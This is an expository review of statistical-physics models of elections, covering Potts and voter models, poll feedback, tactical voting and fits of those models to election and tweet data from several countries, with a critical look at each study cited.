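News coverage may favour one side this week and another the next. Its effect depends on how quickly it changes compared with how long voters take to settle.

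*Polarization and Consensus in a Voter Model under Time-Fluctuating Influences* (Mobilia, 2023) models leftists, rightists and centrists who copy each other. Leftists and rightists never influence each other, but either can convert a centrist or become one. An outside influence switches at random between favouring the two extremes and favouring the centre. In one set of simulations, half of the 200 voters started as centrists, and the influence favoured the extremes 60% of the time. With slow switching, about 60% of runs ended in a permanent split between leftists and rightists, because the outcome depended on which influence was in force. With fast switching, voters responded to the average influence, which slightly favoured the extremes, and about 88% of runs ended in such a split.

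The push can also vary from one decision to the next. Muslim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-disordering dynamics of the q-voter model under random external bias*, modified the two-candidate model in which voters follow unanimous groups. In their version, a voter sometimes ignores the group and follows an outside cue, which randomly favours candidate A or B. They find that either candidate can hold a lead if the cues are only slightly biased, but not if the bias is large. For groups of two, with voters following the cue 20% of the time, solving their equations shows that A can keep about 82% of the vote even if 55% of the cues favour B. If 70% of the cues favour B, A falls from 70% of the vote to about 7%.

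The effect of a media push also depends on when people listen to it. In the model in *The external field effect on the opinion formation* (Azhari and Muslim, 2023), voters follow the media only when the people they consult are divided. In simulations of 10,000 voters, a media-backed opinion that started with 1% support took over completely if voters were persuaded only by a unanimous group of five and followed the media at least 21% of the time when the group disagreed. When voters instead followed the majority of a group of four, no media push was strong enough to guarantee a takeover. A single supporter is enough to divide a group of five, but under majority rule voters turn to the media only when the four are tied. That takes two supporters, who rarely end up in the same group when support is at 1%.

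### Do polls push voters towards the leader?

A single published poll acts as a push towards the current leader if it makes voters more likely to back whoever is ahead, which is called a bandwagon effect. The push has the opposite sign if the poll makes voters more likely to back whoever is behind, which is called an underdog effect.

Controlled experiments mostly find a bandwagon effect. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. Showing them polls increased votes for the most popular option by 7% on average, at the expense of both minority options and moderately popular ones. The effect was consistent across electoral systems and political issues. If 7% means an increase from, say, 40% to 42.8%, the equivalent field is h = 0.12, over four times the field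 needed to remove the jump in a three-way race. People probably hold weaker views about such organisations than about the parties they vote for, so the effect in a national election may well be smaller.

Two studies using survey experiments with real parties also find a bandwagon effect, but both define it by whether a party's support is rising or falling. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behavior*, found the effect in a large national survey experiment in Denmark. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* finds it strongest when voters learn that a party is gaining. A party that climbs from 5% to 8% would benefit even though it is far behind, so the effect does not always favour the leader.

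Polls can also affect who votes. *On public Opinion Polls* tested an equilibrium theory in the laboratory. The theory predicts an underdog effect, in which people who learn that they are in the majority vote less, because others will win the election for them, and people in the minority vote more. Participants showed a bandwagon pattern instead, which the experimenters traced to an exaggerated belief that one's own vote would be decisive. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of research on turnout, cites several recent studies in which the bandwagon effect raised participation among the leading candidate's supporters. A change in turnout can alter the result without changing anyone's preferred candidate. Everybody votes in the Potts model, so it can represent such a change only by treating abstention as another option.

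Evidence from actual votes is less consistent. In Swiss referendums, close polls raised turnout and helped the trailing side, while elsewhere voters who had seen early results moved towards the frontrunner. *How Anxiety and Enthusiasm Help Explain the Bandwagon Effect* combined 2,772 media reports on polls with a panel of 1,064 people during the 2013 German election campaign, and found that polls influenced vote choice partly through the emotions they aroused. The effect depended on how the media presented the polls, so the same numbers could push voters differently. *The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021), which draws on ten experiments in six countries, still described the effect of polls on voting as uncertain.

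A push towards the leader is therefore a reasonable first assumption for a single poll, but people do not always react this way. Some voters may join the winning side while others feel sorry for the losing one. The poll would then act more like the opposed campaigns in the House model than like a uniform field, and strong individual reactions could average out to a small effect.

An external field also describes a bandwagon well only between polls, because the push changes with each new result. If polls are accurate and frequent, and voters respond in proportion to each candidate's published share, a bandwagon effect of strength b changes J to J + b. The mean-field model already assumes that voters know how the whole electorate is voting. They may know this from polls, in which case adding a separate bandwagon push would count the same influence twice.

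## Polls that turn voters against the leader

The plain ferromagnet predicts landslides that grow with the number of candidates. Elections for mayor in Brazil look quite different.

Araripe, Costa Filho and colleagues, in *Plurality Voting*, analysed the 2004 elections, in which about 103 million people in 5,562 cities chose among up to 14 candidates per city. Where only two candidates stood, the number of winners fell off exponentially with their distance from 50%:

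number of winners with share v ∝ exp(−(v − 0.5)/0.08)

Under this formula, the average winner gets 58% of the vote, and about 8% of winners get more than 70%. With three or four candidates, the most common winning share was still close to 50%.

Araripe and colleagues could explain winners' shares in elections with more than two candidates without invoking polls. They assumed that voters first decide whether to keep the current administration, which splits the electorate in two according to the two-candidate curve. One part becomes a candidate's vote, and the other splits again by the same curve, until every candidate has a share. A typical three-way result would be about 50%, 29% and 21%. The model fits the winners' shares well with no further parameters, but runners-up did about 10 points better than it predicts, and third-placed candidates did worse.

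The researchers attribute this to the "useful vote", in which people abandon a candidate with no chance to help or stop the frontrunner. In polls from the 2004 campaign in São Paulo, the top two candidates gained as the next two lost support. So both the close races and the strong runners-up need explaining.

### A penalty for being ahead

Araújo, Andrade and Herrmann (2010), in *Tactical voting in plurality elections*, tried to explain both by adding the effect of polls to the Potts model. In the notation used here, their energy function is

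energy = −K × (number of neighbouring pairs that agree) + α × (leader's share − runner-up's share) × (number of votes for the leader)

With α = 0 this is the ordinary Potts model. A positive α makes lopsided results less likely. Araújo and colleagues sum up the competition between polls and neighbours in a single ratio:

R = (α/K) / ((K − critical K)/critical K)

The numerator of R is the influence of polls relative to that of a neighbour, and the denominator is how far the coupling exceeds its critical value. A clear majority appears at R = 0, but when R is large the leader has barely more than 1/q of the vote.

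The simulations used square grids of 2,500, 5,625 and 10,000 voters, with 50,000 samples. They best matched Brazilian two-candidate races when α/K was 0.0069 and K was 1% above its critical value, so R = 0.69. Without polls, that K would give the leader 84% of the vote on a very large grid. The same parameters also reproduced the winners' vote shares in races with three and four candidates, and the runners-up's shares in races with three. On a small-world network of 2,500 voters, in which 10% of people had a fifth contact, R = 0.46 fit the results for every number of candidates.

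Fitting a model to one set of elections and then matching others is a real success, but I would discount it somewhat, at least for the winners.

 The splitting model of Araripe and colleagues already matched those without polls, so the runners-up are the more informative test.

The critical K also rises with the number of candidates, so to stay 1% above it, K must be 0.890 with two candidates, 1.015 with three and 1.110 with four. Voters would have to care 25% more about their neighbours' choices in a four-way race than in a two-way race. If K stayed at 0.890, a three-way race would be in the disordered state.

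The data are also inconsistent. Araújo and colleagues, who averaged the elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008, report that over 99% of winners had less than 70% of the vote. The curve that Araripe and colleagues fitted to the 2004 elections gives about 92% for two candidates. The difference matters because R depends heavily on how quickly large victories become rare.

### Feedback is not a field

Unlike an external field, poll feedback depends on the current result and acts against whoever is ahead, so it treats all candidates alike.

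In a two-candidate model where every voter hears every other, a poll that turns voters against the leader in proportion to the lead only weakens the pull towards agreement. It reduces the strength of that pull from J to J − α, where α is the strength of the reaction to the poll, whereas a bandwagon effect would increase it. The electorate behaves exactly as if voters cared less about what others think. The poll produces new behaviour only when people follow their neighbours but react against the overall result.

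Writing the feedback as an energy also changes its meaning. Araújo and colleagues say that the tendency to vote tactically should be proportional to the gap between the top two, so a tie should produce no push. But suppose a voter switches from the runner-up to the leader in a two-way race. The leader gains a vote, and the gap grows by 2/N, which raises the penalty for all of the leader's existing supporters. The energy therefore rises by

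α × (1 + 2 × gap)

This is α in a tied race and 3α near unanimity. Voters would have to behave as if they considered how their own vote affects the penalty on everyone else's.

If voters instead respond in proportion to the last published gap, and polls are frequent, the push is α × gap and the matching energy is α × N × gap²/4. The table shows how much each version reduces the probability of a result, compared with a tie, for 2,500 voters and the fitted α of about 0.0061.

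| Leader's share | Poll term treated as an energy | Voters respond to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 52% | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 55% | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.014 | 0.54 |
| 84% | 0.0002 | 0.17 |

The first version falls off exponentially from a sharp peak at 50%, much like the Brazilian results. The second is a Gaussian, which is nearly flat around a tie. So the exponential comes from the push that remains when the race is tied, but in the verbal description there is no push at a tie.

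Araújo and colleagues derive the exponential for the case where polls matter far more than neighbours, but their derivation leaves out entropy. Among 2,500 voters who ignore each other, chance alone makes a particular 55–45 result about 270,000 times less likely than a tie, while the fitted poll term only halves its probability. The distribution of results would therefore be a narrow Gaussian. With an α this small, the exponential can appear only in the opposite case, where neighbours have enough influence to make lopsided results fairly common.

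The shape of the Brazilian curve doesn't show which version is right, because the curve pools cities of very different sizes. A mixture of narrow Gaussians from large cities and wide ones from small cities can also have a sharp peak and a long tail.

Polls also arrive late, and an energy function cannot represent this because it depends only on the current votes. In *Delayed interactions in the noisy voter model through the periodic polling mechanism*, Kononovicius, Astrauskas and colleagues (2024) instead used a revision rule in which voters sometimes choose independently and otherwise copy the last announced poll, which is already one polling period old. When polls are far apart, support oscillates, but the poll results still settle into a steady distribution, which is narrower than if voters copied each other directly. For one choice of parameters, the standard deviation of a candidate's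 share falls from 22 to 17 points, and the narrowing is greatest at an intermediate polling period. Delay can therefore make races closer even when voters follow the polls and nobody dislikes the leader.

If voters oppose the leader, delay can make the lead switch between candidates. Suppose there are two candidates, and voters respond only to the last poll and have time to settle before the next one. The new gap between the candidates is then about −α/2 times the old one. If α is above 2, a small lead reverses and grows with each poll. The fitted α is hundreds of times too small for this to happen.

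### Why the fitted strength depends on the size of the city

The poll term grows in proportion to the number of voters. With the fitted α, it multiplies the probability of an 84–16 result relative to that of a tie by exp(−8.8) for 2,500 voters, exp(−35) for 10,000 and exp(−3,500) for a million.

The energy needed to divide a grid into two blocs depends on the length of the border between them, which grows only with the square root of N, the number of voters. The poll term grows faster, so in a large enough city it always outweighs the pull toward agreement, and the electorate splits almost evenly.

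The average margin then approaches 2/α, or about 330 votes, however large the city is. That would be about 1.8% of the vote in a city with 18,500 voters, the average number per Brazilian city in 2004, and 0.03% in a city with a million. The average margin in two-candidate races was about 16%. For the percentage margin to stay the same across city sizes, α has to fall roughly as 1/N. A voter in a city of a million would then be 400 times less sensitive to the same published gap than a voter in a town of 2,500.

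This weakens any interpretation of α as a psychological trait. Araújo and colleagues match the data with a weighted average over their three grid sizes, so the fit also depends on the weights. They also conclude from the tails of the winners' distributions that polls affected mayoral elections similarly in the United States and Canada, and more strongly in Brazil. But in their model, a country with larger cities would also show Brazil's steeper tail.

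The model gets the direction right in one case. Araújo and colleagues find that landslides in the 2008 US presidential election happened mostly in counties with few voters. But small counties may also have less varied populations, which would produce landslides even without polls.

### Do weak candidates lose their voters?

The French sociologist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality elections with a single ballot tend to become contests between two parties. This is partly because supporters of a candidate who can't win have a tactical incentive to vote for one of the top two.

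In Brazil, only cities with more than 200,000 voters can have a runoff for mayor. Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, used this rule to compare single-ballot elections with those that allow a runoff, and found that the single-ballot system causes voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two. The effect is stronger in close elections, and differences in the number of candidates don't explain it.

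Tactical voting therefore does happen in these elections, but the poll term of Araújo and colleagues describes it poorly. In their model, the push grows with the gap between the top two, whereas Fujiwara finds more desertion when the race is close. The push also acts on the wrong people, because if voters respond to the published gap, it drives them away from the leader but gives them no reason to prefer the runner-up to the third candidate. The energy version does reward a third candidate's supporter for moving to the runner-up, because this narrows the gap, but the reward disappears once the top two are level. The poll term is then zero, whether the split is 50–50–0, 40–40–20 or 33–33–33.

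Araújo and colleagues base their assumption about large leads partly on *Modeling the Influence of Polls on Elections* (Restrepo, Rael and Hyman, 2009), but that paper's model supports the opposite assumption. It covers exit polls published while people are still voting, and it separates committed voters from those whom polls can sway. In a close race, voters who can be swayed may rally behind the strongest rival of a candidate they dislike. When one candidate is far ahead, they either stay at home or join the winning side, which strengthens the leader. In one simulated five-party election, releasing the polls an hour late changed the winner.

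The borders between blocs might produce two-way races even if the poll term doesn't. Suppose the voters form a 50-by-50 grid. A border between two equal blocs breaks 50 links, whereas dividing the grid into three equal blocs with straight borders breaks at least 83. The polls keep the top two level, and the pull toward agreement works against a third bloc, which would break more links. The result would look like Duverger's law without tactical voting, because people would leave the third candidate when their neighbours did.

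This effect is probably weak at the fitted coupling, which is so close to the critical point that a border can take many paths, and the resulting entropy cancels most of the penalty for having one. For two candidates, the net penalty is about 0.018 per voter along the border, compared with a K of 0.89 for each broken link. A border across the 50-by-50 grid therefore reduces the probability by a factor of only about 2.4. Maps of the simulated votes could show whether borders are responsible. If they are, the third candidate's supporters should be scattered rather than grouped in a region.

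Two-way races are also possible without geography, but only if feedback is strong. In the mean-field model with J at about 4.3, a split of 45%, 45% and 10% is an equilibrium, but normally one of the joint leaders soon pulls ahead. If voters respond to the gap, the split becomes stable once α exceeds about 2.1, roughly 300 times the fitted value.

### Two camps of equal size

Tactical voting cannot explain a close race between only two options. Devauchelle, Szymczak and Nowakowski (2024), in *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections*, give the examples of the Brexit referendum, in which Leave won 51.9%, and the Polish presidential election of 2020, in which Andrzej Duda won 51.0%. They propose that people tend to agree with their friends but dislike the prevailing opinion. Each voter's opinion is +1 or −1, and

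energy = −(sum of the products of connected voters' opinions) + ε × N × (average opinion)²

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(−β × energy)

The average opinion is the gap between the two sides, and ε is the sensitivity to polls. The inverse temperature is β, so the Potts coupling K is 2β. Because the poll term is quadratic, the push against the leader is proportional to the gap and is zero in a tie, so here the energy agrees with the verbal description.

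In simulations with 94 voters at low temperature, the electorate became unanimous when ε was 0. With ε = 1, it split into two camps of nearly equal size, and on average 90% of a voter's neighbours shared that voter's opinion. If voters had ignored each other, the vote would also have split nearly 50–50, but only half of a voter's neighbours would have shared that voter's opinion. When the network had a narrow neck, the border between the camps settled there.

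The 2020 Polish vote divided along a border that disappeared a century ago, when Prussian, Austrian and Russian rule ended. Devauchelle and colleagues suggest that people still have fewer ties across that line, so a political border there leaves fewer connected people in disagreement. They call this explanation speculative. Lasting cultural differences between the regions, which would act as local fields in the model, would produce the same map.

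The model's most distinctive prediction concerns size. On a disc-shaped network, a border through the middle costs 8√(N/π), while unanimity costs ε × N. The two are equal when

N = 64/(πε²)

or about 20/ε². Smaller electorates should be nearly unanimous and larger ones evenly split. The change is a first-order transition, with the usual hysteresis. An existing split can persist in electorates as small as about a fifth of this size, and an existing consensus can persist in larger ones.

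To test this, Devauchelle and colleagues collected 168 two-way elections held since 1990 in 31 countries. Margins were typically large in countries with fewer than about a million voters, and about 7 points in larger ones. The 80% interval for the number of voters at which the transition occurs is 600,000 to 3 million. A transition at one million implies an ε of about 0.0045.

The change with size is in the data, but polls may not be the cause. Small countries differ from large ones in many ways, and the sample includes only a few of the smallest, such as Iceland, Cape Verde and Montenegro. Margins in electorates below 300,000 also peak around 45 points (72.5% to 27.5%), far from the unanimity the model predicts at low temperature. The model produces a 45-point margin only if β is within a fraction of a percent of its critical value.

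Long-distance friendships could also prevent a split. If a network has random links across the country, half of them join people in opposite camps, and their number grows with N just as the poll term does. With ε at 0.0045, one such link for every 220 voters would cancel the advantage of splitting, however large the electorate. Devauchelle and colleagues acknowledge that the split state might not exist on scale-free networks.

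### On which side of the critical point?

The two camps can form only if β is above its critical value, which is ln(3)/4, or about 0.27, on a triangular lattice. Devauchelle and colleagues estimate β from the Polish polls. In the split state, their theory gives

β × ε = 1/(2 × N × variance of the average opinion)

They put the real change in opinion at about 0.5 percentage points of Duda's share, or 0.01 on the scale of average opinion. With 16.4 million voters, β × ε is then about 0.0003, and dividing by ε gives β ≈ 0.07.

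This β is only a quarter of the critical value, on the disordered side, although the paper describes it as near critical. The formula assumes that two camps exist, but they could not exist at β = 0.07. Only about 54% of neighbouring pairs would agree, and chance would move Duda's share by about 0.016 points, roughly a thirtieth of the movement used to estimate β. The uncertainty in the transition size doesn't remove the contradiction, because the interval from 600,000 to 3 million gives a β between 0.05 and 0.12, still below the critical value.

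An appendix to the published paper gives a second estimate of the movement of opinion, 0.2 points instead of 0.5. Because β depends on the square of this number, the lower estimate raises β to about 0.42, which is above the critical value. β equals the critical value when the estimate is about 0.25 points. The estimates come from about 40 polls over 20 days, whose results varied by 1.4 points, slightly less than sampling error alone would produce for polls of 1,000 people. Such data can't determine which side of the critical point Poland was on.

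The sizes of the margins are harder to reconcile with the model. If β × ε is 0.0003, the average margin should be about 1.4 points with 5 million voters and smaller with more. In the 65 elections with more than 5 million voters, the average was 7.1 points. Those margins also follow an exponential distribution, whereas the quadratic poll term gives a Gaussian for electorates of any one size. Differences between candidates could widen the margins, but then fields would account for much of their size.

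### The sign of the feedback

Both models assume that a lead in the polls costs the leader votes. The experiments described earlier mostly found the opposite.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phase transitions in voting simulated by an intelligent Ising model*, assume that a lopsided poll makes people conform more to their neighbours. Their coupling is 1 + k × gap², where k is the strength of the feedback. They find that a majority can form even when voters stand in a line, where the ordinary model never has one. Stronger feedback turns the continuous transition into a jump. (For the line, the paper gives the value of k at which this happens as 1.115, but its equations and simulations imply 0.115.)

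A majority forms on the line only if the feedback is treated as an energy. In Xu and colleagues' energy function, a voter who joins the leader also widens the gap and so strengthens the coupling everywhere. This amounts to a direct push toward the leader, although they say that polls strengthen local agreement without one. Without this push, voters on a line who follow the heat-bath rule reproduce only a fraction tanh(K) of any lead. That fraction stays below 1 however much the polls raise K, so the lead disappears. In the mean-field version, removing the push doubles the feedback needed for a jump, from k = 1/6 to k = 1/3.

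Restrictions on publishing polls could help to determine the sign of the polls' effect in real elections. Mavridis and Ortuño-Ortín cite a survey that found blackout periods before elections in 38 of 83 countries, and note that Greece shortened its blackout from 15 days to one in 2014. Margins should be wider after a two-week blackout if polls turn voters against the leader, and narrower if polls create a bandwagon. Voters would still remember the earlier polls, so the difference might be small.

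## What fits to elections and online data show

A lopsided vote count alone doesn't show social influence, so researchers have looked at how vote shares fluctuate over time and differ between districts. In both cases, it is hard to rule out explanations that don't involve influence.

### Tweets about five elections

Nicolao and Ostilli used tweet counts published by other researchers and a Brazilian news site, with each tweet assigned to a candidate by keyword. They compared two models. In the independent model, each message supports a given candidate with a fixed probability, which is equivalent to a Potts model with fields and no coupling. The interacting model is the mean-field Potts model with a coupling J and no fields. They chose between the models mainly by how the candidates' shares varied together.

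| Election | q | Period of the tweets | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil 2014, first round | 11 | 300 minutes around election day | Independent |
| Brazil 2014, second round | 2 | A similarly short period | Impossible to tell |
| UK 2010 | 3 | 6–12 May, from election day on | Interacting |
| Spain 2016 | 4 | 6–26 June, up to election day | Independent |
| India 2014 | 3 (two candidates plus "sentiment") | 70 days | Independent |

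Sentiment is the number of positive tweets minus the number of negative ones, which Nicolao and Ostilli treated as a third candidate.

With two candidates, whatever one gains the other loses, so the models differ only in the size of the fluctuations. That size can't distinguish them, because Nicolao and Ostilli fitted an "effective" number of messages, 10 to 100 times smaller than the real one. They attribute the difference to people and bots repeating the same messages. But influence also enlarges fluctuations, so a smaller effective number can account for fluctuations that influence caused. The same problem arises in an even race with any number of candidates.

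The models can be distinguished when one of three or more candidates leads. With a split of 67%, 17% and 17% at the critical coupling, influence makes the variance of the leader's share about 13 times what it would be with independent messages, but the variance of the gap between the two rivals only 1.9 times. Changing the effective number of messages multiplies both variances by the same factor, so it can't reproduce this pattern.

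If news steadily moves attention towards one party, that party's share can change a lot while the gap between its rivals hardly changes. In the UK data, the three parties start level, one pulls ahead over the first three days, and the other two stay almost equal. Nicolao and Ostilli see this as a Potts electorate settling into its ordered state, and they argue that news could hardly have affected preferences once people had voted. But the election had produced no majority, and the parties spent those days negotiating over who would govern. David Cameron became prime minister on 11 May. A party in the middle of such talks would attract tweets even if nobody copied anyone else.

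The method also assumes that the probabilities stay constant, which is hard to reconcile with a race that changes from even to lopsided. The UK series covers only seven days. It is the interacting model's one clear success, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The Brazilian tweets show why online data may not describe an electorate. The PSDB candidate led in tweets around the first round and the PT candidate led around the second, which Nicolao and Ostilli interpret as a phase transition between the rounds. But in the official count, the PT candidate, Dilma Rousseff, led in both rounds.

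### Why the couplings look critical

Nicolao and Ostilli report that the coupling J was close to its critical value in every election, and conclude that a large random fluctuation decides the winner of such an election. They suggest that strong candidates keep cancelling each other's gains, which holds the electorate at the boundary between order and disorder.

A simpler explanation follows from the formula for a lead without fields, J = ln(x/y) / (x − y). For three candidates, any leader's share x from just above 33% to 80% gives a J between 2.746 and 3, which ranges from 1% below the critical coupling to 8% above it. For any number of candidates, a leader's share of 50% gives exactly the critical coupling. The table shows how far the resulting J is from its critical value.

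| Leader's share | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | – | +49% |
| 30% | – | – | +14% | +24% |
| 40% | – | +4% | +5% | +9% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +1% | −1% | −2% | −5% |
| 70% | +6% | +1% | −2% | −8% |
| 80% | +16% | +7% | +3% | −8% |

So near-criticality is largely built into the method when there are two, three or four candidates. Suppose three candidates get 60%, 20% and 20% of the vote because voters who ignore each other prefer the first one. A field of h = 1.10 and a coupling of J = 0 would describe this electorate correctly, but the formula without fields gives J = 2.747.

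The constraint is weaker for the first Brazilian round, with 11 candidates. A leader with 20% would give a J of 7.64, far above the critical 5.12. But any leader's share from about 39% to 95% gives a J within 10% of the critical value, so a near-critical J mostly shows that one candidate had a large share of the tweets. The formula also assumes one leader and ten equal rivals, whereas the top three candidates in the official count had about 42%, 34% and 21%.

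The Spanish and first-round Brazilian results support this explanation. In both, the fitted J was near its critical value, even though the independent model described the data better. India is an exception, because the fitted J oscillated widely over the 70 days.

Nicolao and Ostilli did try adding a field. The fit improved, but J and h then fluctuated so much that they rejected it as inconsistent with steady conditions. Such fluctuations are what one would expect when the data can't separate the two. For the 60–20–20 split, any combination with

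h = 1.10 − 0.4 × J

fits perfectly, including J = 0 with h = 1.10 and J = 2 with h = 0.30. Small changes in the shares can then produce large changes in both numbers. The instability is therefore poor evidence against fields.

This objection doesn't apply to the near-critical coupling in US House races, which Korbel and colleagues estimated from who won.

### Four models and 42 sets of results

Comparing districts avoids some of these problems, since one election provides hundreds of results. Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues (2024), in *Opinion Models, Election Data, and Political Theory*, did this for four countries:

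- six US presidential elections from 2000 to 2020, using the Democratic share of the two-party vote
- 20 UK general elections from 1945 to 2019 (all except 1966), using the Conservative share of the Conservative and Labour vote
- the second rounds of five French presidential elections from 2002 to 2022, using the winner's share
- the German elections of 2017 and 2021, using 11 party results, each as one party against all the others

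The fits treated each district as an independent repeat of the same election and matched each model's long-run distribution to the spread of district results.

All four models have two opinions and let everyone influence everyone else. One is the mean-field magnet, with J, h and the number of voters N as parameters. Two are versions of the model in which a voter switches only if a consulted group is unanimous. They add "zealots", who never change their minds and can represent newspapers or politicians as well as people. The fourth is the reinforcement model, in which voters copy others but pay less attention to the opposing side.

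The reinforcement model and one version of the group model assume "weak effects", meaning that voters almost always copy a random person and any departure from plain copying shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. In the "strong effects" version of the group model, the zealots are a fixed fraction of the electorate, so their influence doesn't shrink as N grows.

Gsänger and colleagues used two tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions, and a p-value below 5% usually counts as a rejection. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares models by how probable they make the data, with a penalty of 2 points per parameter. A lower AIC is better, and differences of up to 2 points mean little. The totals below are from the tables in their appendix.

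| Model | Parameters | Lowest AIC | p-value below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, weak effects | 4 | 28 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| Unanimous group, weak effects | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Mean-field magnet | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Unanimous group, strong effects | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The magnet model scores better in seven comparisons, each time by about 2 points or less, which is roughly the credit it gets for having one fewer parameter. When it scores worse, the gap is often much larger. The reinforcement model scores 46 points better for the 2022 French result and 78 points better for the right-wing party AfD in 2021.

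The Potts model passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 35 of the 42 cases. The test is lenient here because the researchers fitted the parameters to the same data they used for the test. If several quite different rules can pass it, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

Some of the fitted values also cannot describe real voters. The strong-effects group model gives groups of −281 and −242 voters for France in 2007, and an electorate of 0.085 voters for France in 2022. The reinforcement model fits much better, but its parameters for the German Left Party in 2017 are −1,510 and 4,806, compared with values mostly between −20 and 60 in the UK. It also fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for that party, whose support differs sharply between the former East and West Germany. Gsänger and colleagues suggest treating the two regions as separate populations.

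### Why the magnet needs so few voters

The magnet's fitted N ranges from 12 to 430, although real districts have many thousands of voters. The fitted values are so small because chance fluctuations largely average out in a big electorate. For 50,000 voters who ignore each other, the standard deviation of a share in an even two-way race is 0.22 percentage points. Influence between voters raises it, but only to 3.6 points at the critical coupling. Any stronger coupling produces two separate peaks as N grows. Vote shares across UK constituencies in the post-war elections differed by about 14 points and usually formed a single broad peak, which a magnet with a realistic number of voters can't reproduce.

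Modellers therefore replace N with a smaller "effective" electorate, assuming that people vote in clusters. For a constituency with 70,000 voters, N = 50 would mean 50 blocks of 1,400 people, with everyone in a block always making the same choice. Gsänger and colleagues call the procedure "slightly dubious but pragmatic".

It also makes J hard to interpret, because a small N and a strong coupling both widen the spread. In the UK fits, a small N can easily replace a strong coupling, and vice versa. The last column gives the spread that each fitted magnet implies.

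| UK election | Fitted J | Fitted N | Spread between constituencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0 | 12.1 | 14 points |
| 1950 | 0 | 12.2 | 14 points |
| 1951 | 0 | 13.1 | 14 points |
| 1955 | 1.5 | 43.8 | 13 points |
| 1959 | 1.7 | 63.2 | 13 points |
| 1964 | 1.1 | 22.4 | 14 points |
| 1970 | 0.66 | 15.1 | 15 points |

Taken literally, the fits imply that British voters did not influence each other in 1951, influenced each other strongly in 1959, and had mostly stopped doing so by 1970, yet the spread of the distribution hardly changed. Only subtle differences in the distribution's shape distinguish the effect of J from that of N, and those differences could have many causes. In eight of the 42 cases the fitted J is practically zero, so the model is equivalent to at most a few dozen independent voters.

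The weak-effects models don't need an effective N. Plain copying tends neither to enlarge nor to shrink a lead, so the shares can drift far from their average even in a huge electorate. The spread of the shares depends on the number of zealots, and if that number stays fixed as the electorate grows, the spread stays the same too.

The drawback of this solution is that vote shares return to their average very slowly. With ten zealots among 70,000 voters, a voter who reconsiders has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of consulting a zealot, and without reinforcement a deviation from the average takes about 7,000 rounds to fade. If a round takes a day, that is 19 years. Such slowness would help explain why some districts vote the same way for decades. But the fits assume that the electorate has already reached its long-run distribution, so conditions would have to stay the same for even longer.

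A more basic problem is that the fits treat districts as repeats of one election. A mining town and a wealthy suburb would vote differently even without any social influence. If voters ignored each other, local fields with a standard deviation of about 0.56 would produce a spread of 14 points.

In the US fits, J rises from 0.015 in 2000 to 2.1 in 2020, and Gsänger and colleagues interpret a similar trend in the reinforcement model as growing polarization. In the fitted magnets, the spread between districts grew from about 13 to 17 points. That change is real, but it could have happened because like-minded people moved to the same places, or because urban and rural interests diverged. The two peaks in the 2015 UK results, which the researchers describe as a predicted phase transition that occurred, could also reflect two kinds of constituency.

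### Fits without social influence

*Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections* (Pal, Kumar and Santhanam, 2024) presents a model with no adjustable parameters in which voters never influence each other. Each district has three candidates, and each candidate gets a random weight between 0 and 1. Each voter then independently chooses a candidate with probability proportional to that candidate's weight. In Potts terms, J is zero and each candidate has a local field equal to the logarithm of its weight.

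The only input from real elections is the number of people who voted in each district. Pal and colleagues compared the predicted margins between winner and runner-up with data from 34 countries, and found good agreement in 32. The exceptions were Belarus and Ethiopia, where other evidence had already raised doubts about the elections. For large districts, the model predicts that the margin μ, as a fraction of the votes cast, has the distribution

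P(μ) = (1 − μ)(5 + 7μ) / ((1 + μ)² × (1 + 2μ)²)

Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2025), in *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics*, extended the comparison to the votes of winners and runners-up in India. The model matched them in polling booths with about a thousand voters and in parliamentary constituencies with about a million. It needed two candidates for the booths and three for the larger units, in line with the effective number of parties in each. (This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so two equal parties count as two, and a tiny third party adds almost nothing.)

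These results are impressive for such a simple model, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The comparisons use numbers of votes as well as percentages, and a winner in a large constituency has many votes simply because many people voted there. In India's larger units, the distribution of winners' votes closely follows the distribution of turnout even before any model is applied.

Pal and colleagues also divide every margin by the average margin, so their test doesn't check the average itself. The formula above implies an average margin of 20% of the votes cast, and the same method gives 39% for two candidates. The actual average was about 16% in two-candidate Brazilian mayoral races and about 7% in large two-way national votes. Uniform random weights therefore can't be a general description of how candidates differ.

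Independent voting doesn't rule out earlier influence, either. The weights are inputs to the model, and a candidate could have a large weight in a district because people there persuaded each other before the election.

A model in which voters influence each other can produce similar margins. *Order-disorder-order transitions and winning margins' scaling in kinetic exchange opinion model* (Biswas, Annapurna and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each person supports one of two parties or is neutral. When two people meet, one moves towards the other's opinion or, with probability p, away from it. If everyone can meet everyone else, one party leads when p is below 1/4. Above 1/4, neither party leads, and the margins across groups of voters resemble those that Pal and colleagues found in most countries.

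Below 1/4, the margins look more like those in the suspicious elections. Biswas and colleagues point out that a genuine landslide could therefore cause the same deviation as fraud. They compared the model with five US landslides, including 1936 and 1984, and five close US elections, including 1960 and 2000. The distribution of state margins differed clearly between the two groups, as in the model. The difference was much weaker in the UK, perhaps because third parties win many votes there.

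The comparison is only qualitative, and a landslide doesn't require an ordered phase. A candidate with a national advantage gains in most states at once, which shifts the distribution of margins in the same direction as ordering would.

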